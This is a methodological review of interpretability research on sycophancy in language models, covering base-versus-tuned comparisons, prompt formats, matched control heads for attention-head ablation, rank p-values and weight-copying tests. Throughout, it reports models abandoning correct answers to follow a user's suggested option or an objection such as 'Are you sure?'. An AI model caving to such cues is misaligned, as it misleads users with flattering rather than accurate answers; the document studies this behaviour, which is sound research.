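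Their rule is to fix the list of known items before the intervention, divide by all of them, and separately report the share of answers that followed neither source. This prevents the intervention from changing the list, but a list taken from the starting model can bias a comparison with a trained one. If training made the model forget some of the 1,089 facts, the prompt would have no memory to compete with on those items, and the model would seem to have learned to follow evidence. A safer comparison would test which facts each model knows without any intervention, then fix the list to the facts both know. Gupta and Gupta did restrict their paired tests on two other datasets to items both models knew.

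### How chat format removes most of the base model's items

Prompt format selects items too, because it determines which questions a base model can answer at all. Gupta and colleagues compared six base models with their tuned versions, once with both in plain text and once with both in chat format. They started from 455 items and kept those that both models answered correctly without the cue:

| Model | Plain text: items | Base caves | Tuned caves | Chat format: items | Base caves | Tuned caves |
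|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 70% | 62% | 37 | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 207 | 71% | 25% | 51 | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 173 | 75% | 58% | 40 | 0% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 142 | 33% | 43% | 31 | 19% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 254 | 51% | 19% | 207 | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 294 | 25% | 8% | 88 | 20% | 15% |

In chat format, tuning seems to increase caving a lot in the first four models. But their base versions answered only 11 to 16 percent of the uncued questions correctly in that format, which left between 31 and 51 matched items. In plain text, tuning lowered caving in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Caving also fell in Gemma-2-2B, from 70 to 62 percent, but that could be chance (p = 0.32). Tuning significantly lowered caving in four of the six models in plain text.

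The base models' accuracy of 11 to 16 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so they were probably not attempting most of the questions. A base model in chat format may tend to give the same letter whatever the question. It would then be correct whenever that letter was right, and it would keep giving the letter when the cue appeared. Matching on correct answers would count this as resistance. That would explain why the Llama base model caved on none of its 40 items, although the published figures don't test this explanation.

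OLMo-2 is the exception. Its caving rate rises from 33 percent before tuning to 43 percent after, even in plain text. The base model alone caved on 14 items and the tuned model alone on 28 (McNemar's test, p = 0.04). But these rates come from the logits of the answer letters, and in plain text the base models wrote the letter with the highest logit on 60 to 93 percent of prompts. When Gupta and colleagues scored the generated text instead, the rates were 37 and 44 percent and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.21). Both p-values are also somewhat too small, because some items share a question. Tuning may well have made OLMo-2 easier to mislead, but by about 10 points rather than the 58 points in the chat comparison.

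Plain text is not a perfect solution either, because people use tuned models in chat format. A third comparison gives each model its usual format. Gupta and colleagues published figures for this on 383 items fixed in advance, using the Llama-3.1-8B base model and a version that the Tulu-3 project made from it by supervised fine-tuning:

| Model and format | Correct without the cue | Caving on the items it knew | Rise in probability of the cued option |
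|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 77% of 183 | 0.31 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0% of 11 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned, chat format | 56% | 63% of 216 | 0.47 |

If both models use chat format, fine-tuning seems to have created the behaviour. If each uses its usual format, the base model follows the cue more often, but the cue raises the probability of the wrong answer more in the tuned model.

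Format also determines whether a researcher can search for heads in the base model. On the matched items, the Llama base model had about 130 flips in plain text and none in chat format. A study that uses only chat format can't rank the base model's heads by the flips they reverse, so it has to choose heads using the tuned model.

### The July 2026 study of alignment tuning

In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven types of cue on five model families and concluded that tuning shapes the tendency to follow cues more than pretraining does. Three of the five researchers, Gupta, Zhang and Jin, also wrote *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which followed in October.

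The researchers gave each base model the same text as its tuned version and used the tuned model's tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, so that only the weights would differ. Four of the five base models produced 0.2 to 4 percent as many flips as their tuned versions.

Comparing numbers of flips also compares how many questions each model could answer. The study's counts of flipped and resisted items, where "resisted" means that the model kept its correct answer, allow a comparison of rates instead:

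| Model | Base: flips out of flipped and resisted items | Tuned: flips out of flipped and resisted items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral-7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

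The first four tuned models had three to eight times as many countable items as their base versions, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast by the same factor. The extra items explain only part of the result, though, because the corrected rates are still far apart.

Prompt format is the more likely explanation for the rest. Qwen, which the July study treats as an outlier, is the only one of the five base models that has many countable items and the only one that caves more than its tuned version. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data, some of which came from instruction-tuned models, might explain its behaviour. If so, the data may have taught the base model to read chat-style prompts, which would let it show a tendency that the other base models could not show in that format. When the cue is a misleading argument for a wrong option, the OLMo-2 base model has no flips and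 no resisted items. Gupta and colleagues note that base models rarely produced a readable answer letter in this condition.

#### Borrowing the tuned model's flips

The base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to look directly for an internal signal of caving. Instead, they ran the base model on the prompts where the tuned model had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activations could separate the two groups. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations and tested it on a held-out dataset. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped item ranks above a randomly chosen resisted one, so 0.5 is chance.

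In the tuned models, the directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above a random direction. In the base models except Qwen, they scored 0.01 to 0.09 above a control computed on the uncued prompts, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. The study concludes that tuning amplifies the direction "three- to fivefold".

These two figures have different baselines because the control for question difficulty lowers only the base models' scores. For suggested answers, the base direction scored 0.70 and the tuned one 0.83. These are 0.20 and 0.33 above chance, an increase of less than twofold. For the five other cue types in the comparison, the averages were 0.54 and 0.73, so the increase is about sixfold even when both are measured from chance.

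The borrowed labels are a subtler problem, because they make the tuned model's flips the standard for both models. The two models from the start of this section each flip on 300 of 1,000 questions and share 150 of those flips. A perfect detector of the tuned model's flips scores an AUROC of 1.0 on the tuned model's labels. A perfect detector of the base model's flips marks 150 of the 300 items that the tuned model flipped on and 150 of the 700 that it did not, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. Measured from chance, the tuned model's signal seems 3.5 times as strong, although the models flip equally often and each detector is perfect for its own model. Borrowed labels could therefore produce an amplification of three to five times, though this does not show that the July result is an artefact.

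#### What the two studies agree on

Both studies find that most base models rarely follow cues in chat format and that most tuned models do, though in both the Qwen-2.5-7B base model caves more than its tuned version. Both also find that the first stage of tuning is enough to make models follow cues in chat. In the July study, OLMo-2's flip rate rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. In the October study, short tuning runs on ordinary examples made the Llama base model cave at least as much as a full fine-tuning run did.

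The two studies disagree about what pretraining had already supplied. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites the July study as an example of how a chat-format comparison can make tuning seem to have built the mechanism. The studies also examined different things. The July study found that the seven types of cue mostly have distinct directions in the activations, while the October study found that four types largely share the same heads. Both findings could be true, since one head can carry several signals. The plain-text results weaken the July study's claim about where the behaviour originated, but they do not show that tuning left the directions unchanged.

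### Matching how firmly the models hold their answers

Two models can start with different preferences even when they are tested on the same items in the same format. Suppose the base model prefers D to B by 1.0 on the logit scale and the tuned model prefers it by 4.0. A cue that moves both models 2.0 towards B will switch the base model's answer to B and leave the tuned model's answer at D. Only the base model then counts as caving, even though the cue influenced both models equally.

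Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these two quantities in 13 checkpoints from five families. The gap is the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that preference. They found that tuning made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice two to twenty times larger. When given the suggestion "I think the answer is X", the tuned models flipped less often than their base versions, although the push was no smaller.

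This makes the plain-text results in *Many Biases, One Circuit* harder to interpret. Tuning lowers Gemma-2-9B's caving from 71 to 25 percent, but the tuned model may be giving the cue less weight, or it may just be holding its original answers more firmly. Firmness seems to matter, because the fine-tuned Llama, tested in its usual format, caved less often even though the cue changed its probabilities more.

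To compare models at equal firmness, Yao and colleagues sort each model's known items into five groups by gap and compare groups with similar gaps. The two models are then no longer compared on the same items. A gap that is large for a base model may be small for its tuned version, so matching on firmness can mean comparing the base model's easiest questions with the tuned model's hardest ones. It is sensible to report both the push on identical items and the flip rate at similar gaps.

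Yao and colleagues also ran every checkpoint in both formats and found that the chat template "neither creates nor removes the behavior". This seems to conflict with the finding that base models barely function in chat format, but Yao and colleagues began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", so the base model only had to supply a letter. Gupta and colleagues describe an answer marker only for their plain-text prompts, so a missing marker may account for much of the base models' poor performance in chat. Adding one is an easy way to keep more items in a comparison.

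The results were different when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure gave up at most 20 percent of their answers in nearly every firmness group. The released tuned models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and every tuned checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The researchers had to leave out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

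They conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from tuning. Finding the same heads at work in both models on single prompts therefore doesn't show that those heads explain why the tuned model backs down in conversation.

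## Comparing the chosen heads with matched control heads

A head effect is hard to interpret without a comparison, even when both models are tested on the same items in a format they can both process. Suppose patching sixteen chosen heads reverses 60 percent of the tuned model's flips. Patching any sixteen heads overwrites part of the model's computation, so some of that 60 percent may come from the number of heads or their layers. Researchers therefore build a control pool of other heads, matched to the chosen ones on stated properties. They draw sets of heads from the pool and run the same test on each set to estimate what an arbitrary choice would have achieved.

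### Building the pool

The pool can be built by adding one requirement at a time:

1. Draw as many heads as the chosen set contains.
2. Take them from the same layers, in the same numbers. If three chosen heads are in layer 17, every control set needs three heads from layer 17.
3. Exclude the chosen heads, and never use a head twice in one set.
4. Prefer heads that behave like the chosen ones, for example in where they attend and how large their output is. Measure this on prompts that are not in the final test.
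5. Draw many sets, and run the same intervention on each with the same held-out items.

The first three requirements are enough for a useful test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the right continuation is the fourth word. Huang ablated every head in turn on 100 prompts, kept the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word, and measured each one's effect again on another 100 prompts. On those new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

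| Heads, measured on the new prompts | Average effect in nats | Range of the middle 90 percent of sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 sets of five from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind did as well as the chosen heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also stable across the two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

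Three of the five chosen heads are in layer 0. Huang drew their three replacements together, without repeats, from the other nine heads in that layer. Independent draws could have picked the same head two or three times.

These control sets required no extra model runs, because Huang already had a score for every head and only had to average five at a time. The test therefore covers heads removed one at a time. A study that patches its chosen heads jointly has to patch each control set jointly too, which takes 8,000 patched runs per model with 200 sets and 40 held-out flips.

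#### Matching on behaviour

*Copying Before Suppression* also matches on behaviour. It studies sentences that mention Mary once and John twice, where the right next word is "Mary". Early in training, the Pythia models (a family with public checkpoints) prefer "John". The researchers found a set of heads that copy the repeated name and so contribute to this error. For each of these heads, they looked for others in the same layer with similar values on six features:

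- attention from the end of the prompt to each of the three name mentions (three features)
- the size of the head's output
- how strongly the output pushes towards the repeated name
- how much the value the head reads at the first mention depends on which name is there

They put the features on a common scale within each layer and ranked the candidates by their distance from the chosen head.

A coarser way to match heads is to sort them into bins. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to images in vision-language models. They divided heads into five bins by how much each attends to the image, and drew every control head from the same layer and bin as the head it replaced.

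Close matches may not exist in a small model. The released Pythia-160M model has twelve heads per layer. Four of the chosen copying heads were in layer 9, which left eight possible matches in that layer. A study should therefore report the average of each matched feature for the chosen heads and for the controls, so readers can see how well the matching worked.

The control sets also need to be tested on the same prompts as the chosen heads. In the released Pythia model, replacing the outputs of the 21 copying heads with an average improved the model's preference for the right name by 0.804 logits on one set of held-out prompts and by 1.092 logits on the prompts used for the control comparison.

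Comparing the chosen heads with control heads cannot reveal a faulty intervention, because the same fault affects both groups. Huang started from existing code that zeroed a slice of an attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together, so the code did not remove any single head. The code's scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

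### The rank p-value and its floor

The usual summary of the comparison is a rank p-value:

p = (1 + control sets with an effect at least as large) / (1 + control sets drawn)

The 1s in the p-value formula count the chosen set as one more draw. If the chosen heads were another random draw from the pool, they would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Huang's five heads beat all 1,000 control sets, so p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.001.

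The p-value cannot fall below 1 divided by one more than the number of draws, however strong the chosen heads are. This matters most in a study that tests several lists of heads, because the smallest p-value then has to clear 0.05 divided by the number of tests:

| Control sets drawn | Smallest possible p | Most tests that a 0.05 threshold allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
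| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |

Kadir and Sonntag used twelve methods to choose 100 heads each from Qwen3-VL-8B and compared each list with 20 control sets. Several lists beat all 20, but with so few control sets, none could have survived a correction for twelve tests. The researchers then drew 250 control sets for the two strongest lists. Both lists beat all 250, and the corrected p-value was 0.048.

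Comparing the chosen heads with a single control set is unreliable because scores vary widely between random sets. One of Kadir and Sonntag's tests forces a set of heads to attend to one part of a picture and measures how far the model's answer follows. On this test, individual layer-matched random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. The two earlier studies that Kadir and Sonntag examined each compared their heads with one random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in that range.

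Averaging the control sets can also mislead. One list of heads scored 0.173 on this test, while its 20 control sets averaged −0.086, and the confidence interval for that average reached only 0.003. Two of the 20 control sets still did at least as well as the chosen heads, giving a p-value of 0.14. The p-value depends on how much individual control sets vary, which the confidence interval for their average doesn't show.

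#### Why the p-value is not enough

A rank-based p-value also ignores how far the chosen heads' score is from the controls' scores. *Copying Before Suppression* ran its comparison on the released model and, as a check, on a separately trained model with the same architecture. It scored each set of heads in two ways. The two-name measure is the correct name's lead over the repeated name. The three-name measure is the correct name's lead over the higher-scoring of the repeated name and an unrelated third name.

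| Model | Measure | Chosen heads | 200 control sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Two-name | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 | 0.005 |
| Released | Three-name | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained | Two-name | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained | Three-name | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 | 0.015 |

The p-value is 0.005 in three rows, but the chosen heads beat the best control by more than 1 logit in one of them and by 0.003 logits in another. In the last row, two control sets did at least as well as the chosen heads. The evidence that the chosen heads are special is therefore strong in the released model and marginal in the other.

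Conversely, a negligible effect can be enough to beat every control set. In another of Kadir and Sonntag's experiments, two lists of heads scored only 0.004 and 0.001 on a test where the largest attainable score was 0.716, but both beat all 100 control sets because the controls all scored almost exactly zero. A study should report the chosen heads' effect and the range of the controls alongside the p-value.

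### When the matching rule changes the answer

Kadir and Sonntag's results also depend on how they matched the controls. When they forced heads to attend to part of a picture, none of the twelve lists of heads beat all 20 layer-matched control sets, but four beat all the control sets that were also matched on attention to the image. Someone who had used only the second kind of control could have reported that those four lists were special.

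This result is surprising because stricter matching usually makes the controls stronger. But the averages of the attention-matched pools ranged from −0.29 to +0.43, and the chosen heads can easily beat an unusually weak pool. Twenty draws from such variable pools are probably too few to settle the question. Kadir and Sonntag treat the steering results as not specific to the chosen heads, at least at the steering strength they used, which seems right.

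Kadir and Sonntag got a steadier result from another test, in which they blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how much worse the model did when the picture contained the answer. Seven of the twelve lists beat every control set under both matching rules. The researchers also built sets of heads meant to cause general damage, such as every head in three neighbouring layers or 400 random heads, but these scored at most 0.025, against 0.125 for the strongest list. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002, so attention to the image could not explain the result either.

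Using two control pools, one matched on layer alone and the other on both layer and behaviour, takes little extra work once the code exists. If both give the same result, the choice of matching rule matters less.

### Control heads that nobody searched for

The main objection to a random control pool is that the comparison is unequal. A researcher finds the chosen heads by searching through hundreds of candidates but draws the control heads at random. On the items used for the search, the chosen heads will beat the controls even if no head has a real effect.

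In the running example, suppose that all 1,024 heads have a true effect of zero, and that noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 0.048. The top sixteen will average 0.12 on the ranking items. The averages of random sets of sixteen will center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the chosen heads will be ten standard deviations above them. They would outscore a million control sets despite having no true effect, and more draws or closer matching would not fix this.

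Some published comparisons have this weakness in part. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. A greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, found sets of 1 to 12 heads. Ablating these sets removed 66 to 92 percent of the shift, against 2 to 7 percent for random sets from the same layers. But in three of the four letter orders, each count has only one possible prompt, so the search and the evaluation used identical prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and also report better evidence. They ablated eight heads found on letter strings while the model answered ordinary English prompts about which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8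 for random sets matched by size and layer. The search had not used these prompts, so the random sets were a fair control.

#### Testing on held-out items

The simple solution is to compare the chosen heads with random control heads on held-out items. In the all-noise example, the sixteen chosen heads would average zero on those items, as would any other sixteen.

Comparing the chosen heads with matched control heads can support the claim that the chosen heads matter more than arbitrary heads, but it doesn't show that they are the only heads a search could have found. If real effects decrease gradually from the strongest head to the weakest, another search could find a different set that is nearly as good.

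#### Giving the controls the same search

Alternatively, the researcher can also search the control pool. After setting aside the chosen heads, the researcher draws a random pool from the rest, ranks its heads on the same ranking items, keeps the best k, and measures them on the same test items. Repeating this with many random pools gives a distribution of test results for searched controls.

In the running example, where real effects follow a bell curve and the ranking scores have a reliability of 0.8, the results for sixteen heads would be:

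| Heads | Effect on ranking items | Effect on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Best sixteen of all 1,024 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| Best sixteen from a random half of the remaining heads | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| Sixteen random heads | 0 | 0 |

The chosen heads have a much larger effect than random heads on new items, but control heads found by searching half of the remaining heads have three quarters of the chosen heads' effect. A paper that compared its heads only with random sets could present them as the mechanism when they are just the strongest of many heads whose effects decline gradually. If a few heads do dominate, the searched controls will have a much smaller effect than the chosen heads.

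Another way to equalise the search is to shuffle the labels and repeat it, so that there is no real effect to find. For patching, a researcher can randomly choose +1 or −1 for each question, multiply every head's effect on that question's items by it, rerank the heads, and record the average effect of the top k. This takes no new model runs if the researcher stored every head's score on every item. Repeating this a thousand times shows how strong the best k heads look when no head has a consistent effect.

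Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, used a related check on Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads that was assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records. The study scored heads at tokens where the model chose a code, then at ordinary places in the text where it made no choice, using a random letter in place of the code. At these ordinary positions, the procedure still declared 309 heads significantly helpful and 282 significantly harmful. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's score at these positions before ranking the heads. With that correction, testing one half of the ordinary positions against the other half found no significant heads.

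Comparing the heads against shuffled labels is a weaker test than comparing them against searched controls. It shows that the best heads do something, but any model with a working mechanism will pass, and so would many other lists of heads.

Saha Roy also ran a matched control in a training experiment where smaller student models learned to imitate the large one, partly by matching where it attended when it made decisions. In each student, the training acted on forty heads chosen by a causal ranking. To test whether the ranking mattered, Saha Roy compared this version with one that used a fixed pool of random heads. Both versions went through the same selection on validation data, so the ranked version did not get extra chances to score well. The ranked version scored 0.065 higher on a measure of how much of a decision the student's own top heads carry, and 0.032 higher on accuracy in assigning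 codes (micro-F1).

This is a fair comparison of two methods, but it uses only one random pool, and the smallest possible p-value with a single control is 0.5. Other results in the same study also give reason for caution. In one student model, forty random heads did about as well as the ranked ones in a quarter of runs. In extensions to question answering and programming, the selected random-head version came out ahead.

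### Over-matching and contaminated controls

A researcher can match the controls too closely. Suppose the claim is that tuning made certain heads attend to the cued letter. If the researcher matched the controls on attention to the cued letter in the tuned model, the pool would fill with heads that tuning changed in the same way, and the difference between the chosen heads and the controls could vanish even if the claim were true. It is safer to match on properties that could produce a large effect without the proposed mechanism, such as layer and output size, and to leave out properties that belong to it.

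Two of the six features in *Copying Before Suppression* are close to this line. A head that reads whichever name appears first and pushes towards the repeated name is nearly a copying head by definition. In the separately trained model, where the best control set reached +0.316, some control sets may contain copying heads that the selection missed. The published figures are consistent with both this explanation and the chosen heads being unremarkable.

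A control pool is contaminated when it contains heads that belong to the mechanism, most simply when the chosen heads are left in. Huang excluded the chosen heads from the layer-matched sets but drew the random sets from all 144 heads, so about one random set in six would contain at least one of the five chosen heads. Those five account for about half of the random sets' average effect of 0.029, which would be about 0.015 without them. This did not change the conclusion, because the chosen heads had an effect of 0.412, but the same contamination could hide a weaker effect.

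Heads just below the cutoff are harder to deal with. If a mechanism uses 25 heads and the researcher keeps the top 16, the other nine remain in the control pool. Excluding a margin of, say, the next 16 heads removes most of them, but it also leaves weaker controls, which makes the chosen heads look better. Reporting the comparison with and without the margin shows whether the exclusion changes the result.

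### Comparing changes instead of effects

Each of these comparisons is made within a single model. Gupta and colleagues patched random sets of heads in their tuned models, and the comparison shows that the chosen heads matter there. But the result would be the same if the base model already used those heads in the same way, so a control pool tested only in the tuned model gives no evidence on whether fine-tuning installed them.

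The same gap appears in *Copying Before Suppression*, which compares checkpoints of one training run. The copying heads' harmful effect became much smaller later in training. The researchers had chosen these heads because they were harmful at the early checkpoint, so selection alone would make them look less harmful at any other checkpoint. They ran the 200 control sets only at the early checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from selection.

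To test for installation, a researcher has to measure the chosen heads and the controls in both the base and fine-tuned models, then compare how much each group changed. Even then, random controls are not enough. In the running example, where tuning only reshuffles head effects, the chosen heads gain 0.029 on new items. Random sets gain nothing on average, and with 40 test items only about one in 200 would gain that much. The comparison would therefore give p ≈ 0.005 for strengthening, although tuning strengthened no more heads than it weakened.

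The controls have to be as strong as the chosen heads in the tuned model, because selection on the tuned model favours heads that are strong there. The design has four steps:

1. Choose the heads, using one group of items if the choice involves ranking.
2. On a second group of items, measure every head in the tuned model. For each chosen head, find others in the same or neighbouring layers with about the same effect.
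3. On a third group, measure the chosen heads and the controls in both models.
4. Subtract the controls' tuned-minus-base change from the chosen heads' change. Repeat with many control sets and compute the rank p-value.

Suppose the chosen heads have an average effect of 0.10 in the tuned model. These invented cases use the running example's correlation of 0.7 between the two models:

| What tuning did | Chosen heads, base effect | Change in chosen heads | Change in random controls | Change in controls of equal tuned strength |
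|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled all head effects | 0.07 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Reshuffled and amplified all heads 1.5 times | 0.047 | +0.053 | 0 | +0.053 |
| Installed the chosen heads, reshuffled the rest | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.03 |

Against random controls, the chosen heads seem to gain in every row. Against equally strong controls, they gain only in the last row, by 0.07. This method tests whether the chosen heads changed more than others, so it misses an amplification that affected every head, as in the second row. The comparison of spreads across all heads covers that case.

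Regression to the mean can affect step 2, because controls picked for a high measured effect will show a smaller effect on the third group of items. If the chosen heads average 0.10 there and the controls average 0.08, the matching has failed. Using more items in step 2 helps, and so does multiplying the candidates' scores by their reliability before matching.

#### When the chosen heads are simply the strongest

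Matched control heads must be as strong as the chosen ones. They exist if the researcher picked heads by their role, such as attending to the cued letter, or took the list from another study. If the chosen heads are the sixteen strongest in the tuned model, few or no equally strong heads remain for comparison.

In that case the researcher can shuffle the model labels by randomly choosing, for each head, whether to swap its tuned and base scores on all items. After each of a thousand such shuffles, the researcher repeats the whole selection on the scores now labeled "tuned" and measures the gap on the test items. If tuning only reshuffled the effects, the real gap of 0.029 will fall in the middle of the gaps from the shuffled data.

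This test is weak when tuning installed only a few heads. If it installed four, all four keep their original labels in one shuffle in sixteen, and those shuffles produce gaps about as large as the real one, so the p-value would be around 0.03 at best, however strong the four heads are. With so few heads, their individual scores in the two models are more informative than any p-value.

#### Partial versions in published work

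Huang's study makes this comparison between two tasks instead of two models. Removing the five chosen heads worsened performance by 0.412 nats on the copying task and 0.273 on simple addition, a difference of 0.139. For random sets of heads, the 95th percentile of this difference was 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition. Even a small p-value would have been hard to interpret, because Huang chose the heads for their effect on copying and the random controls did not have equally large effects on that task.

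Saha Roy measured a change through training, with random heads as a floor. The figures below show how much of one kind of coding decision returns when the researcher transplants forty heads' outputs from one patient's record into another's. The student model is SmolLM3-3B, and the top forty heads come from a new ranking in each version:

| Version of the student | Its own top forty heads | Forty random heads |
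|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.416 | 0.107 |
| After ordinary imitation training | 0.476 | 0.098 |
| After imitation training that also guided attention | 0.771 | 0.123 |

The top heads gained 0.355 with guided attention, while random heads gained 0.016. Saha Roy ranked the heads separately in each version, which avoids the bias towards the trained model that a single list would introduce. But the random heads are much weaker than the top ones, so comparing the two groups shows only that training did not raise the contribution of heads in general.

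The middle row is a different kind of control, a second training run without attention guidance. It gained only 0.060, so most of the increase came from guiding attention rather than from imitation training alone. Of the trained students' top forty heads, 27 to 38 were already on the list from before training, which suggests that the extra training mostly strengthened heads the student already relied on.

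## Testing by intervention whether tuning changed the heads

A head's effect can grow after tuning even if its own weights stay the same, and comparing it with matched controls cannot show whether this has happened. To find out what changed, a researcher has to intervene in both models, or move weights, attention patterns or activations from one model into the other.

### Ablating the heads in both models

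Removing heads from a tuned model shows that the model needs them now, but not when it began to need them. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) removed the same heads before and after training. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 784-head model pretrained for mathematics. They zeroed one head at a time, measured how much worse the model predicted the text of 50 Olympiad-style problems, and subtracted half the corresponding decline on 50 trivial sums. Across three scans with resampled problems, they found 47 heads in common and dropped one that the model seemed to need for everything.

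They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on maths problems. One version saw the problems that engaged the remaining 46 heads least, and another saw a random selection. They zeroed the 46 heads in all three models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Model | Accuracy points lost without the 46 heads |
|---|---|
| Before the reinforcement learning | 81.0 |
| After training on the least engaging problems | 86.0 |
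| After training on random problems | 84.2 |

Ablating the 46 heads lowered accuracy by 81.0 points in the untrained model and by 84 to 86 points in the trained models, so the untrained model already depended on those heads. Someone who had ablated only the trained models might have concluded that training built the ability into them.

The researchers also argue that training must have used an existing pathway, because the trained models would have lost far more accuracy than the base model if training had built new ability into the heads. The results can't support this argument, because accuracy can't fall below zero. The base model dropped from 81.2 percent to 0.23 percent, and the trained models started only a few points higher, so they could not have lost much more even if training had made the heads far more important.

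Zeroing so many heads also damaged the models generally. In 73 to 88 percent of cases, the scoring software could not find an answer in the output. The researchers describe the ablation as coarse and claim only that the heads are critical for generating mathematics. Under a gentler intervention, such as halving the heads' outputs, the models could still perform differently from each other.

The same floor affects another of their results. Ablation erased one trained model's small lead over the other, but two models that both score near zero can't differ by much. On GSM8K, two of the six random sets of 46 heads from the same layers reduced the lead more than the identified heads did, which gives a rank p-value of 3/7, or 0.43.

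The researchers chose the 46 heads on the base model, using problems outside the test, so noise in the trained models could not have influenced the list. Choosing heads this way favours those the base model already used over any that training added. That bias weakens any claim that training added nothing, but not the claim that the base model already needed these 46 heads.

### Copying weights between the models

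If tuning installed a role in a head by changing its weights, restoring the base model's weights should remove the role. Gupta and colleagues tested this on six heads (three readers and three writers) in each of two tuned models: Gemma-2-2B's instruction-tuned version and Tulu-3's supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. They restored the heads' query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and their output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. In other runs, they restored one whole attention layer.

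They also ran a positive control, copying weights from the tuned Llama into its base model. Without it, a null result might only mean that copying weights never changes anything in this setup. Caving here is the share of all cued prompts in a fixed set that the model answers with the cued option:

| Weights copied | Receiving model | Caving before | Caving after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights for the six heads, or for one attention layer | Tuned Llama | 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
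| Base weights for the six heads, or for one attention layer | Tuned Gemma | 1.00 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Tuned MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | Llama base | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| All tuned weights in layers 0 to 11 | Llama base | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Restoring the base weights left caving almost unchanged, as did copying the heads' key and value weights in the Llama model. In the positive control, copying the twelve tuned layers into the base model raised its accuracy on uncued chat prompts from 3 percent to 72 percent, close to the tuned model's 74 percent. This shows that copied weights can change behaviour and suggests that the tuned behaviour comes from those layers. Much of what they carry is probably the ability to answer a chat prompt at all.

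The positive control moves far more weights than the test does. Moving twelve complete layers can change caving, but moving only six heads' query and output weights might not produce a visible change even if those weights carried the difference. A closer control would move the same kind of weights in a few heads where researchers know those weights matter.

Gupta and colleagues also copied the tuned heads into the base models, but they regard this as weak evidence. The base models answered only 3 and 17 percent of the uncued prompts correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for a cue to overturn. Repeating this test in plain text, which base models can handle, would be more informative.

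Even a clean null result can't rule out changes elsewhere in the network, because a copied head still reads whatever the receiving model's earlier layers produce. Suppose tuning changed layer 5 so that the last position of a chat prompt now carries a signal meaning "answer here", and L17H24 copies the cued letter only when it receives this signal. Inside the tuned model, L17H24 with its base weights would receive the same signal and behave just as the tuned head did. Tuning would have changed when the model uses the head without changing the head itself. The test can therefore provide evidence that tuning didn't install the mechanism in these heads' weights, but it can't show that tuning left the mechanism's behaviour unchanged.

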